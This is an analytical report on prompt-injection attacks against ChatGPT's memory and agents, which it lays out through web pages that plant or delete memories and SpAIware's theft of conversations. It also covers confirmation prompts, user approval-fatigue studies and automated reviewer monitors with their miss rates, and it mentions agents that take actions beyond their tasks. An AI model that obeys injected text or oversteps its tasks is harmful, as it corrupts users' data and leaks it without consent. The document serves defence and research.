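The new programme explicitly covers prompt injection. To qualify, an attacker's text must make a victim's agent perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information at least 50% of the time. Reports of other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents must show "plausible and material harm". According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, Connectors and other ChatGPT tools are in scope. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with clear recommendations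 for fixing them.

By these rules, some of Rehberger's demonstrations would have had a good chance and others almost none:

| Demonstration | Success rate | Harm | Would it qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page creates an unwanted picture | Often worked | Almost none | No |
| Web page adds memories, first attempts | A few successes, unreliable | Depends on the memory | Probably not |
| Web page adds memories, later versions | "Close to 100%" | Depends on the memory | Yes, if the memory could cause real harm |
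| Web page deletes memories | "Close to 100%" | Loss of the user's stored data | Probably |
| SpAIware | Rehberger gave no rate | Continuing theft of conversations | Yes, if it worked half the time |

The harm requirement would have been the greater obstacle for the memory pages. A false note about ice cream would probably not qualify, so a researcher today would do better to show that the same technique can plant a dangerous medical claim.

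The 50% rule is a reasonable way to sort reports, since a model's answers vary and OpenAI's staff need to reproduce a problem to study it. But it is a poor measure of danger, because even an unreliable attack can reach many people and its success rate can rise quickly, as Rehberger's did. In their March post, Shadwell and Spânu give the example of a malicious email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It worked 50% of the time in testing, just enough to meet the new rule.

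## Asking the user first: the proposal of 2024 and the evidence by 2026

OpenAI's 50% rule measures how often a model falls for an attack. In May 2024, Rehberger assumed that the model would sometimes fall for one and recommended giving the user a chance to stop the resulting action. OpenAI has since added approval steps to many parts of ChatGPT, though apparently not to memory. Several studies have measured how well people respond when an agent asks for permission.

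### What Rehberger proposed

The strictest version of the proposal appeared in Rehberger's first post on Embrace The Red. He argued that ChatGPT should not call tools automatically once untrusted content has entered the chat. If it does, the user should first see what the action will do and be able to refuse it. Dangerous operations, such as deleting all memories, should always require confirmation.

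The second Embrace The Red post narrowed the ban on automatic calls to cover only "sensitive or powerful tools". This makes the rule much more practical, because opening a web page is a tool call, and under the strict version ChatGPT would have to ask before opening a second page.

The second post also recommended taint tracking, in which the software marks data from untrusted sources and restricts actions once that data is in the context. The software could then show the user how trustworthy the chat was. Rehberger suggested having ChatGPT read Bing's condensed copy of a page instead of connecting to the site, which would give an attacker less control over the text.

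### What a confirmation needs

A confirmation step can protect the user even when the attack on the model succeeds completely. In the deletion demonstration, the software would have paused the model's tool call and asked the user whether to delete every memory. A user who had only pasted a web address would have had good reason to refuse.

Asking the user first works only if the user sees an accurate description of the action. A model under an attacker's control might describe a deletion as routine tidying, so the software should build the description from the tool call itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval screen designed this way, which takes the tool, file and recipient from a record of the agent's calls rather than from the agent's own account. The software also checks again if the details change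 after the user reviews them, because other researchers have shown that an agent may run a different action from the one the user approved.

The approval must also come from the user through a channel the model cannot use. Zapier's authenticated confirmation of 2023 met this condition, but a question the model generates in the chat does not.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and controlling a cursor. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes Operator's requests for user confirmation as mainly a protection against the model's own mistakes. On 100 typical tasks, the model without safeguards made 13 errors. Five were hard to reverse or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

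OpenAI trained the model to request the user's confirmation before it completed a purchase, sent an email or otherwise affected the outside world. In a test of 607 tasks, the model did this in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimated that these confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

The model itself decided when to ask. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) includes part of the system instructions, which Rehberger had obtained. They told the model to ask before the final step of any task with "external side effects", but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a shopping cart. An attacker who can make the model ignore the user's wishes may also be able to make it ignore this instruction.

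OpenAI described confirmations as "speed bumps" for attackers and added a separate monitor that paused Operator when it detected a suspected injection on the screen. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempts in testing and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator also paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

Rehberger tested these protections for Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*. The best confirmation message he saw explained exactly what would happen next and why Operator had stopped. Most were generic warnings that a website might contain conflicting instructions, which left the user to work out what was wrong. He also found cases where Operator didn't ask when it should have, and reported them to OpenAI. His demonstrations later stopped working.

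OpenAI released Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, which OpenAI considered an underestimate. For financial transactions, changes to access permissions and high-stakes messages, the rate was at least 99.9%. OpenAI ran these tests to measure protection against mistakes, so they do not show how reliably the agent asks when an attacker is steering it.

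OpenAI turned off ChatGPT's memory for the agent at launch so that injections could not extract data from it. This protected users without asking them to confirm anything, but the agent lost any help the memories would have given.

### App permissions in 2026

ChatGPT now has a broader permission system for the apps a user connects to it, such as email or cloud storage. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels, although not every account or app offers all of them:

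- "Always ask" requires approval before ChatGPT reads information from the app or changes anything.
- "Allow read actions" lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" lets low-risk actions run, while ChatGPT may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- "Allow all actions" removes the additional approval prompts.

An action may need extra review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Before such an action runs, ChatGPT may show a card naming the app and describing the action.

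Unlike the default settings for custom actions, "Always ask" makes ChatGPT keep asking before it reads from an app, too. But app permissions are separate from ChatGPT's memory controls. If a user chooses "Always ask" for every app, ChatGPT will ask before adding a line to a connected document, but the setting does not cover additions to ChatGPT's own memory.

### Do people stop the dangerous action?

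A confirmation step protects users only if they refuse the right requests. The largest test of this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it had traditionally asked users to approve commands one at a time. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

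Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when they have to approve many actions in a row. But fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in ordinary use. Users rejected only 3% of permission prompts, but 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work. The 3% figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. People may also reject a plan because they want a different approach rather than because they spotted a danger. Still, the 39% figure shows that users will object when they have a whole proposal to judge.

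Anthropic published the study to support replacing most of these prompts in its own product with an automated check. The testers may also have been less careful because their own code was not at risk in the test environment. A shell command is harder for most people to judge than a request to delete their ChatGPT memories. The results are strong evidence against asking programmers to approve long series of commands, but weaker evidence about an occasional question in ChatGPT.

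Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied a situation closer to ordinary use of ChatGPT. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. One group of 34 people saw a plain-language description of every action and approved or refused it.

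This group approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far, but the rate varied widely by action. 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been errors, since a user can reasonably welcome help they didn't ask for. Without the airport call, the approval rate falls to about 32%.

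Another group in the study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, and overall they blocked fewer than the people who had reviewed every action. Yan could not determine why. Choosing "ask" feels cautious but leaves the user to decide later, so the result is a warning about permission settings like ChatGPT's.

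Yan's scripted agent overstepped without an attacker, and 18 actions are too few to show much about fatigue. Hossain and colleagues included attacks. They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious requests, and varied what the approval screen showed. With an ordinary short description, people approved 55% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced it to 32.5%. Approval was lowest, at 24.2%, when the screen organised the same facts into a plain statement of the consequence.

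This supports Rehberger's request for a clearer preview, although only 20 users saw each screen and the gain from the final step could be due to chance. The median decision also took longer, at 33 seconds with the best screen compared with 16 with the ordinary prompt. At 33 seconds each, 50 approvals would take almost half an hour, so software can use detailed prompts only if it asks rarely.

Warnings alone do much less. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that had been compromised, for example by a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. They later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 8.6% of those who saw a single disclaimer at the start had, compared with 20% of those who saw a reminder with every answer and 25% of those interrupted by an alert at the suspicious output. The paper gives inconsistent sizes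 for the three groups, so the differences are less certain than they look.

The study measured whether participants noticed an attack, but they could not block one by refusing a specific action. Still, it shows why a generic alert is a poor substitute for a description of the action. Li and colleagues found that alerts helped most when the output was easy to check, such as a cover letter, and least with complicated material such as email or travel plans. Some people who missed the attack trusted the agent more because it had shown them a warning.

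Evidence from everyday use outside programming is still scarce. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list human oversight among ten principles for managing the risks of agents and call for more research on how that oversight changes once people use agents in practice.

### Automated review and taint tracking

Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to approval fatigue by having another model review their coding agents' actions. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study and did not get worse over a session. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands it would have blocked in the same test. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its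 individual and team plans.

OpenAI's version, for its coding agent Codex, reviews only actions that would reach outside a restricted workspace. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times. The reviewer refused seven of those 720 actions. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

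The reviewer caught 99.3% of simulated injection attacks that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, the categories closest to Rehberger's memory attacks. However, the researchers often agreed that the missed cases weren't serious enough to block. Trębacz and colleagues also found cases where the reviewer could be misled, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

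In an independent test commissioned by Anthropic, attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when the model had full access and 5.8% of the time with automated review. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, but those models resisted almost every attack without it too, so the result is weak evidence of how much the classifier helps.

Taint tracking relies on records instead of a model's judgement. ChatGPT's later ban on using memory after a Connector was a simple rule of this kind. Hossain and colleagues built a more detailed system that starts from the data to be protected. It records which files an agent made from which sources, so it can identify private data in a new file with a harmless name. They tested it on two small open models, with 120 attack runs each. Blocking whatever the system flagged or could not verify cut harmful actions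 from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. The agents completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. When the system had access to only part of the agent's activity, it blocked many more legitimate actions.

Tracking is harder inside a chat. Once a web page is in the context, it may influence anything the model writes. The software can't tell which later tool calls the page caused, so it has to treat them all as suspect. It would also need to keep any memory saved in such a chat marked as untrusted, or it would treat the next conversation as safe even though that conversation contained an attacker's text.

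### Four rules applied to the 2024 demonstrations

The choice of when to ask therefore matters as much as the prompt itself. The table below applies four possible rules to Rehberger's web pages and, to estimate the burden on users, to an invented but ordinary session in which a user plans a trip. In that session, ChatGPT opens six hotel pages, saves a memory that the user likes quiet rooms and draws a picture of the destination. The answers are inferred from how the tools worked in 2024, not from tests.

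| Rule | Page creates an image | Page adds memories | Page deletes memories | Questions during the hotel session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every change to stored data | No question | Asks | Asks | 1 |
| Ask by risk level | No question | Asks only if saving a memory counts as risky | Asks | 0 or 1 |
| Ask after any untrusted content | Asks | Asks | Asks | 7 |
| Ask only when data leaves | No question | No question | No question | 0 |

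If ChatGPT asked the user before every tool use that followed untrusted content, it would catch all three demonstrations, but it would also ask too often. After reading the first hotel page, it would have to ask before opening each of the other five, before saving the memory and before drawing the picture. Most users would soon approve these requests without reading them.

Asking the user only when data leaves their account would miss all three, because the pictures and memories stayed within it. It would still help against the email theft of 2023 and SpAIware. OpenAI's Safe Url check is close to this rule. The zero in the table is based on the assumption that the hotel addresses would pass that check.

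Whether the risk-based rule covers changes to memory depends on how OpenAI classifies a memory. OpenAI lists creating, editing or deleting a record among the app actions that may need review. By that standard, saving a memory and deleting all memories should both count.

Rehberger's narrower proposal combines the best parts of these rules. ChatGPT would ask before changing memory if the chat contained untrusted content, and would always ask before deleting everything. This would catch the two memory attacks and interrupt the hotel session once. It would let the unwanted image through, which is acceptable because the image did little harm. In a chat without outside content, ChatGPT could still save memories without asking.

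Asking before every saved memory would burden users less than the coding studies suggest, so fatigue is a weak objection to it. The 80 users in Zannettou's study had about 26 memories each, whereas programmers may face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts in a day. A more serious problem is that a false memory can look harmless, so even an attentive user might approve it. The prompt would have to show the memory's exact text and name the web page that was open.

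ChatGPT's newer memory system makes it harder to ask the user first, because it revises what it remembers in the background and may have no single tool call that the software could pause for approval. OpenAI could instead periodically show users a list of proposed memory changes that drew on outside content. Users would then review something more like a plan than a permission prompt.
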